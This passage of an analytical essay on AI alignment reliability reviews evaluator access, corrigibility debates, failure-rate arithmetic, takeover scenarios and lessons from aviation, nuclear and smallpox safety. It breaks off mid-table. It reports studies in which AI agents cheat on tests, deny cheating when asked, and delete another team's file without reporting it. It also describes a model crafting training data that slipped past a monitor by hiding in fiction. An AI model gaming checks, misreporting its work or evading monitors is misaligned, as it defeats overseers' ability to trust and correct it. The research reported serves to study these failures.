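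Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

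The restrictions could cause an evaluator to miss warning signs. Before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have connected OpenAI's July outage with the agents' message board that another team had noticed in May. An evaluator with a narrow task and a short list of contacts probably would not have made that connection, and one who stayed only six weeks would also have had to be there at the right time.

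Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. METR took no payment for its assessment, which removes much of this pressure, but it still needs the company's permission to be there.

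A law could make that access a right. Amodei now thinks AI legislation should include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and two kinds of limit on the pace of development. Such a law would help a government supervise its own companies, but a rival government might not believe the evaluators' reports. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit whose findings an American company can redact. International inspectors who could interview staff on neutral ground, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would be more convincing, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to admit them.

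## How reliable alignment has to be

Developers could keep every agreement and still build a superintelligence that works against people, because counting a country's chips and watching a company's staff don't make the AI itself trustworthy. How reliable alignment has to be depends on what people need from the AI, and they could hold it to any of three standards.

- Matching values: the AI wants what people want in every way that matters, so it would act well even if nobody could stop it.
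- Accepting correction: the AI may have some wrong goals, but it is honest with people and reliably lets them retrain it or switch it off. Researchers call this corrigibility.
- Acceptable behaviour under supervision: the AI may have bad goals and may sometimes resist correction, but tests, monitors and limited permissions keep any damage small enough to repair.

An heir who will control a family's fortune after everyone else has died needs to share the family's values, while an employee mostly needs to follow instructions and admit mistakes. A shop can survive an occasional thief if the owner counts the till every night.

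### Fragile values

Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for matching human values in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future shaped by a mind without one important human value could be almost worthless, even if the mind had all the others. His main example is boredom. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of helping a friend without caring whether the friend existed, and so feel helpful forever without helping anyone. Neither would see anything wrong, because each would judge its values by those same values. Yudkowsky claims that several different errors could each ruin the future, not that every error would.

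His examples involve a mind that controls the whole future, with nobody left to object. If people could still retrain such a mind, they would probably notice the endless repetition and correct it. The argument is therefore a good reason not to give an AI permanent, unchecked power, but it doesn't show how accurate an AI's values have to be while people can still correct them.

### Correctable systems

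Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that developers don't have to get an AI's values exactly right, because an AI that is roughly correctable will tend to become more so. Suppose an AI wants to do what its overseer wants but understands those wishes imperfectly. It can still work out that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it helps fix its mistakes. When it designs a successor, it tries to make the successor correctable too. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a stumble in the ravine leads back to the path.

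Alignment errors could stay small if each generation of AI helps people correct the errors it inherits. Suppose each new generation adds one unit of error, and that people lose the ability to correct an AI once its error reaches five units. If errors accumulate, that happens in the fifth generation. If each generation helps people remove half of the error it inherited, the total never reaches two units, however many generations there are. People would still lose the ability to correct an AI if its error jumped by five units at once.

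How reliable alignment has to be depends largely on why the AI accepts correction. Christiano warns that if an AI accepts it only because it expects this to serve long-term goals it shares with its overseer, a slight difference between their goals could make them adversaries. He would rather build an AI that cares directly about what its overseer wants now, including the ability to switch it off. Such an AI wouldn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people dislike being deceived. Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would still make it uncorrectable, and that an AI that learned to accept correction in training might not do so in unfamiliar situations.

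Yudkowsky worries about such a failure. An AI might seem correctable while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principles once it is more intelligent. Jeremy Gillen develops this objection with an analogy in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Engineers have to build an ocean-going cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They can find and fix every leak, but they can't learn from the lake what a storm does to a ship after ten years of wear. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to work that out.

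Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory. When they see bad behaviour, they can train against it until it disappears, but they can't tell whether they removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test. Even a cooperative AI may be unable to warn them, because it might have desires it won't discover until it can satisfy them, much as people sometimes learn what they want only after they become rich.

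Gillen concludes that this way of building AI is almost certain to fail. He reached that estimate by imagining many hidden flaws that could pass every test, and he admits that this might lead him to invent implausible ones. His argument is a good reason to study how AI changes as it gains power and experience, but a weak basis for near certainty.

To help settle the dispute, researchers could give a model a slightly wrong goal, let it help train its successor, and repeat this for several generations. The results would support Christiano's view if the error shrank, especially if it kept shrinking as the models became more capable and had more freedom. They would support Yudkowsky and Gillen's view if the error grew, or if the models became better at hiding it. According to Robert Wiblin, Max Harms, who wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, says that essentially nobody has tested that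 proposal in practice.

### One chance in a million

If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous at each of a million independent opportunities, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A million opportunities is not many for a widely used system. The 30,000 or so agents that worked at Anthropic in August would reach that number after 34 opportunities each. To keep the overall chance of disaster to 1%, the chance at each opportunity would have to be about one in 100 million.

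A mediocre AI with a good monitor can be as safe as a much better AI without one. If the monitor independently stops 99% of disastrous acts, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 63% to 1%.

The calculation assumes that the opportunities are independent, but copies of one model have the same training and often respond to the same situation in the same way. The table compares three cases, each with an average of one disastrous act.

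| How the million opportunities are related | Chance of at least one disastrous act | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 63% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 different situations, each faced by 1,000 copies that act alike | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One situation, faced by a million copies that act alike | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If a single harmful act would be irrecoverable, people are much safer when the copies act alike, but if it would take ten such acts to cause irrecoverable harm, people are safer when the copies act independently.

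Similar copies also let developers learn about all of them by testing one and apply any fix to every copy. But a copy makes a poor monitor of other copies, since it may approve acts it would commit itself. If it does, the chance of disaster stays at 63%.

Agents can also start to act alike because they influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Before any teammate had submitted work, 33% of agents cheated if they knew that passing the visible tests was enough. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

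Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If three agents each had an independent 2% chance of cheating, all three would cheat about 8 times in a million. If the second and third each had a 44% chance after seeing the previous agent cheat, all three would cheat about 0.4% of the time, nearly 500 times as often. A safety plan that multiplies the failure rates of separate agents could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail.

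### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Agents worked through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and researchers ran each version of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

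| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between models ranked next to each other may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, so developers can already make cheating much rarer than some of them do. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

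A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

These results are most relevant to whether models behave acceptably under supervision. A cheating rate of 0.8% may be fine for software that people check before they use it. But over a million similar tasks, it would mean about 8,000 cheats, and a monitor that caught 99% of them would miss 80. Small cheats can also lead to worse behaviour. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

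To accept correction, an AI has to admit what it has done, and the evidence that AIs do this is less encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The test conditions mostly differed from those in Gray Swan's tests, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much honesty has improved since.

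User reports give some idea of what failures look like outside the laboratory. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that people described in public posts. About 79% caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the figures don't give a failure rate because there is no way to count the tasks that went well.

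None of these rates can be extended to superintelligence. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in a million. Even that result would apply only to situations like the tests, which give an agent no realistic opportunity to take over a country. A very capable AI might also recognise that it was being tested. High cheating rates are more informative than low ones, because a developer that can't stop an agent from cheating on ordinary tasks has little reason to expect better behaviour from a stronger one.

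### Screening data and looking inside models

Developers also try to prevent bad behaviour by screening their training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Claude to produce examples that would teach a small experimental model to misbehave but get past a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Claude had unlimited attempts against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

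The researchers deliberately made this contest one-sided, and an attacker without access to the monitor would have a harder job. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and data screening is only one of its defences. But the experiment shows why repeated attempts matter for the reliability of safeguards as well as of AIs. If each new batch of data had an independent 1% chance of getting through and doing harm, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 batches did so. The experiment also produced examples that Anthropic can use to improve its monitors.

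Another approach is interpretability, which means studying the activity inside a neural network to learn what it is doing. If researchers could fully understand a model this way, they could check its goals without relying on its behaviour.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to methods that researchers can test on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, where adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Such methods can help people supervise an AI, but without a full understanding of the model they can't prove that its values match people's.

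### Methods that fail together

If no single method is reliable enough, developers can combine several, but this helps much less if the same causes defeat them all. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai assess seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The table shows some of their main judgements.

| Method | Very large or sudden gains in ability | AI pretends to be aligned | Narrow bad training spreads to other behaviour | Good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations |
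|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from people or another AI | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| An AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Unclear | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |

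Feedback is the standard method today, and it is cheap. A company that added supervision by a weaker AI would gain little protection against these four conditions, because that method has the same weaknesses as feedback. Debate and adjustments to internal activity complement each other much better, because the only one of the four that defeats both is the failure of good behaviour to carry over. However, nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

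An AI without goals of its own looks safest in the table, but Dung and Mai expect it to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They call what developers give up to make AI safe a "safety tax". Companies in a race will tend to choose methods with a low tax, and those methods are the most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that governments fund research on methods with a higher tax.

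Their table records judgements rather than experimental results, and leaves out monitoring, tests and limits on what an AI may do. Adding those could make failures less correlated. But the problem did occur in Anthropic's October experiment, where Claude used carefully chosen training data to spread bad behaviour. Neither feedback nor a weaker supervisor reliably prevents this.

### Partly aligned AI in a competitive world

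An AI that behaves acceptably this year may not keep people safe for a century. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* that people could die out even if the arrival of superintelligence went fairly well. He grants that the first superintelligences are somewhat kind, that experiments on weaker AI are informative, and that good defences stop any one system from suddenly taking over. But he also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority is in charge.

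AI systems can copy and change themselves. Some will try to acquire as many resources as they can, and those will have more descendants with the same tendency. At first there is plenty for everyone, including people. Once the solar system's unclaimed resources run out, AIs that spend part of theirs on human welfare are outcompeted by AIs that don't. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, or change into something else, within 10 to 80 years, and he considers 80 years very unrealistic.

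Suppose 99% of resources belong to AIs that look after people and grow by 10% a year, while the other 1% belong to AIs that spend everything on expansion and grow by 20%. The expansionists will have half of everything after about 53 years. At growth rates of 50% and 100%, this takes only 16 years. A small difference in values can therefore have a large effect, even if nobody attacks anyone.

Raemon also points to empires that took land and resources from weaker peoples, even though their rulers had ordinary human values. He stresses that he is very uncertain about the whole argument. Its weakest assumption is probably that nothing restrains the expansionists for decades. One commenter notes that if defenders could make a region of space impregnable, people there might lose the rest of the universe but would not die out.

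*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the American economy, wages make up about 60% of income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does nearly all the work, companies no longer need employees, and most people lose the income that makes them worth serving as customers. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to its citizens.

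These changes can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI earns more, and can use the money to push laws and public opinion towards further replacement. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. People might remain rich while gradually losing their influence, or they might become unable to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses also want. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

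The economic argument depends on what governments do with the new wealth. If they gave every citizen a secure share of AI companies, people would still have money after they stopped working, though they would need enough political power to keep their shares. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause, or a public revolt against job losses, could give people time to change the rules while they still had influence.

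### Getting help from AI in time

Raemon accepts that superintelligent AIs might see the danger and agree to stop it, but he counts this as a solution only if AIs that care about people act while they are still dominant. In the calculation above, they start with 99% of the resources and could probably enforce a limit on the rest, but after 53 years they would have to fight an equal to do so. Raemon fears the time to act could be much shorter, since fast AI systems might go through hundreds or thousands of years of change in one calendar year.

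Whoever enforced such a limit would need enormous and lasting power. One commenter thinks trying to set that up now could be worse than muddling through, and compares the task to planning for the whole industrial age after seeing a steam engine in 1712. Nobody then could have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet. Raemon replies that people can still rule out some bad plans, even if they can't work out a complete good one.

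People may not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. If they can build a moderately capable AI that accepts correction, it can help them align the next one. Raemon thinks this might work if the first step succeeds and people then move quickly to lasting safeguards. The early AI would not need to share human values, but it would have to be honest about its research.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do useful alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and excessive flattery. Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a method, and trained a model for about 30 minutes to test it. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the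 methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Chen and colleagues chose problems whose solutions existing tests can score. If an AI doing this research makes a mistake, people can see it in the lower score. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence will remain correctable, so on that question a mistaken or dishonest AI could give a convincing answer that people have no good way to check.

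Even if alignment turns out to be easy, developers can fail by rushing it. Suppose a known method fails 1% of the time when a company spends a year testing and repairing each new model, but 20% of the time when it spends only two months. Over five generations of AI, the careful company has a 95% chance of avoiding any failure, compared with 33% for the hurried one. The hurried company might know how to do the work but skip it because a rival is close behind. It might also reuse a method that worked on its last model without checking whether the next one needs a slightly different method.

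## How institutions cope with error

People have kept most of the dangerous technologies they have built under control, even though companies rush their work and governments break promises. The argument that a safe transition to superintelligence doesn't require near-perfection starts from this record. Institutions catch many of their mistakes and survive most of the others, so people might get through the transition with decent alignment, rules with gaps and some luck.

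### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people working to prevent one never become more numerous or influential and nobody has a surprising insight. He calls this possibility "success without dignity", alluding to Yudkowsky's earlier call to face probable defeat with dignity.

He thinks developers first need AI of roughly human ability that does what they intend, and that this could be easy or extremely hard, depending on four things.

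- Accurate feedback: whether training rarely rewards a model for deceiving its supervisors.
- Natural lessons: whether a model more readily learns to do what its supervisor hopes for than to fool the supervisor.
- Supervised steps: whether people judge how a model does a task, rather than only the result.
- Modest goals: whether capable models tend not to form large ambitions of their own.

Someone could still build a more dangerous system later, but by then trustworthy AIs might greatly outnumber the others. One big success by the trustworthy AIs could be enough to keep them in the majority, so safety research wouldn't have to keep up with AI forever. They might find a cheap alignment method that works on stronger systems, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring, or repair software so well that even a very capable AI can't break out.

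Karnofsky considers three objections: AI may become overwhelming before anyone has trustworthy human-level AI, even human-level AI may have dangerous ambitions, and a few bad AIs may be able to defeat many good ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. That could still leave a lot of room for disaster, because if each had an independent 40% chance of being right, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. But even at 50% each, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three were wrong, which is enough for Karnofsky's modest claim.

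One of his conditions has become less favourable since he wrote in 2023. He was somewhat reassured that models then learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed this would change. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's agents learned some of their elaborate cheating that way. But AI has begun to help with alignment research, as he hoped.

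Karnofsky expects society's handling of AI to look terrible up close, as he says most successful human projects do. He compares it to a bed net with large holes, which may still prevent malaria. The comparison supports making many modest improvements rather than searching for one perfect solution.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and think people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

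Much of their confidence comes from the time it takes to put an invention to use. After researchers develop a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

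Organisations move even more slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. Hospitals, for example, become cautious after failures like that of the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so that part of the prediction was little help when the doctor hadn't yet noticed the infection.

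Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to reveal misaligned AI early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible steals them, they argue, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a system's use. They would also limit each system's access to what it needs, audit it, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a stock market crash.

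They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means reducing both the chance that a shock does harm and the damage if it does. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents, build early-warning systems and help defenders adopt AI. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

This is why they reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on freely available models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. If everyone depended on a few models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders could also lose access to tools that determined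 attackers would build for themselves. Hugging Face's staff had a mild version of this problem when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company.

The two authors accept that choosing between openness and restriction is difficult. Open models and competition make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Government restrictions could make a superintelligence easier to control, but they leave society less resilient if AI is a normal technology. For now, the two authors would cautiously encourage openness while preparing to change course.

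Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves. They say the risks come mainly from using AI in the world, so the speed of research matters less. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic already uses thousands of agents in its own research. If hospitals adopt AI cautiously, that does not slow a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one.

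### The argument in 2026

Later in 2025, Kapoor and several forecasters who expect much faster change agreed in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) that AI would remain mostly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks, and to be unsuitable where errors are unacceptable, until at least 2029.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. This is narrower than the original claim that AI's effects would be slow even if research sped up without limit. Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it, and doesn't think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

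By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the obstacles to using AI. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

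METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is compatible with that gap, because the finding covers only well-specified tasks. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) adds a reason for caution: the idea of an intelligence explosion helps sell AI to investors, and METR published its estimate about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. Still, if AI is making AI research much faster, the condition Narayanan attached in July may not hold for long.

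One of the original predictions is already close to failing. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems tied, with the professionals ahead by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The questions covered more than politics, and the AI systems only matched the professionals, but Narayanan and Kapoor had thought that people were already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

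In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) objected when people accepted their view that AI is a normal technology just because OpenAI's GPT-5 model was disappointing. One impressive model shouldn't refute that view either. The better test is how fast hospitals, banks and governments hand over important decisions to AI, and whether they can still take them back.

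### Normal accidents and high reliability

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the supply, and part of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly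 simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow thought extra safeguards could make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. He also thought that managers can't fully resolve a conflict in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises but tight coupling requires strict central control.

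A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have resolved it, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Serious accidents are rare on carriers, even though a young, constantly changing crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck. The researchers found leaders who put safety first, plenty of backup, constant training and close attention to small errors. Even the most junior sailor on the deck can stop flight operations.

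### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history seemed to favor the high-reliability school, since the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. Because both theories could explain a clean record, he looked at near misses and at what the military learned from them.

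Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes many close calls with nuclear weapons, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. One night in October 1962, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

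In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. One of its jobs was to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a lost signal meant a technical fault or an attack. The bomber was there partly to prevent false alarms, but it could have caused a very serious one. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

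The military often learned little from such events. Secrecy kept reports from people who could have used them, and officers had careers to protect, so investigations tended to blame individuals or play down the danger. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how a few unusual organisations work and had never promised that such organisations could avoid every accident. Sagan's cases could also count as successes, since people or equipment stopped each error before it led to a nuclear explosion. But an organisation that hides its near misses loses much of the chance to learn from them.

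An AI company is a worrying case by Perrow's definitions, because nobody fully understands its models and thousands of agents can act on one another's messages within seconds. The company could loosen the coupling by running fewer agents at once, separating their systems or making them wait for approval, but each of these measures would slow it down.

### Commercial aviation

Aircraft are complex and tightly coupled too, but flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a 39-fold improvement. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

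Flying became safer mostly because the industry kept learning from its mistakes. When a plane crashes, investigators recover its flight recorders and publish what went wrong, to prevent another crash rather than to punish anyone. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife and killed 583 people after a captain began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer had asked whether the runway was clear, but did not press the point. Airlines later trained junior crew to challenge captains, and captains to listen. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence, so the industry can learn from errors that hurt nobody.

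Redundancy also helps. An airliner, for example, has two pilots and can fly on one engine. But Boeing gave its 737 MAX a control system that could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty. The system contributed to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018 that killed 189 people. American regulators then estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed, but they let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded the planes only after a second crash, in Ethiopia 132 days after the first, killed another 157 people.

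Even after this failure, the industry could investigate, redesign the system and carry on. Aviation can tolerate many failures, and has recovered from thousands.

### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have to work on their first real test, and they have made many mistakes. A US Senate report found 147 false alarms in the 18 months to June 1980 serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the original satellite and radar data and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused another false warning of an attack.

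On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

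Petrov acted as a human veto, and the separate radar provided redundancy. Historians disagree about how close the world came to war, because Petrov could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might have waited for the radar too. Petrov's being on duty was also partly luck. He later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to follow orders.

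### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. Ten years later it had stopped spreading naturally. The campaign made plenty of mistakes. Health workers first relied on vaccinating most of the population, but outbreaks continued in crowded areas even when coverage was high. They succeeded by finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it.

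This worked largely because smallpox is slow. People usually fall ill about 12 days after infection and are not very infectious until then, and vaccination within a few days of exposure can still protect them. The last person to catch the disease naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia named Ali Maow Maalin, was diagnosed first with malaria and then with chickenpox. Health workers still had time to trace his contacts and vaccinate more than 50,000 people, and nobody caught smallpox from him.

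Smallpox killed one more person, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England. She fell ill in August 1978 and died in September. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory, though nobody proved how the virus reached her. Doctors took 13 days to diagnose her. The authorities then quarantined about 500 people. Only Parker's mother caught the disease, and her case was mild.

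Events moved slowly enough, and the vaccine worked well enough, to contain this error, and governments learned from it. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them away, until only two sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union, officially kept the virus. But in 2014 a scientist found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some still contained live virus. Copies of a dangerous AI model would be much easier to make and to overlook.

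### What survivors can learn from surviving

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and the 77 years since have passed without a nuclear war. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be 46%. At 2% it would be 21%. The record gives good reason to doubt a yearly risk only if that risk is above about 4%.

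The problem is worse for disasters that leave no survivors. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom point out that people can never find human extinction in their own past, however likely it was. They therefore can't judge the risk by counting past cases, as they can with plane crashes.

Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this survivorship effect. Suppose 500 worlds have a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and another 500 have a 5% risk. After 77 years, about 463 of the safer worlds and about 10 of the more dangerous ones remain. People in all the remaining worlds see the same record of no extinctions. On one view, they should conclude that they are probably in a safer world, since 98% of the remaining worlds are safer ones. On another, they have learned nothing about their risk, because they could not have seen any other record. Near misses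 are useful evidence on either view because people survive to count them, and Sagan found a worrying number.

### A hazard that adapts

The aviation, nuclear and smallpox cases also differ from superintelligence in ways that make each source of protection less reliable.

| What absorbed the error | Example | Why it might fail with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
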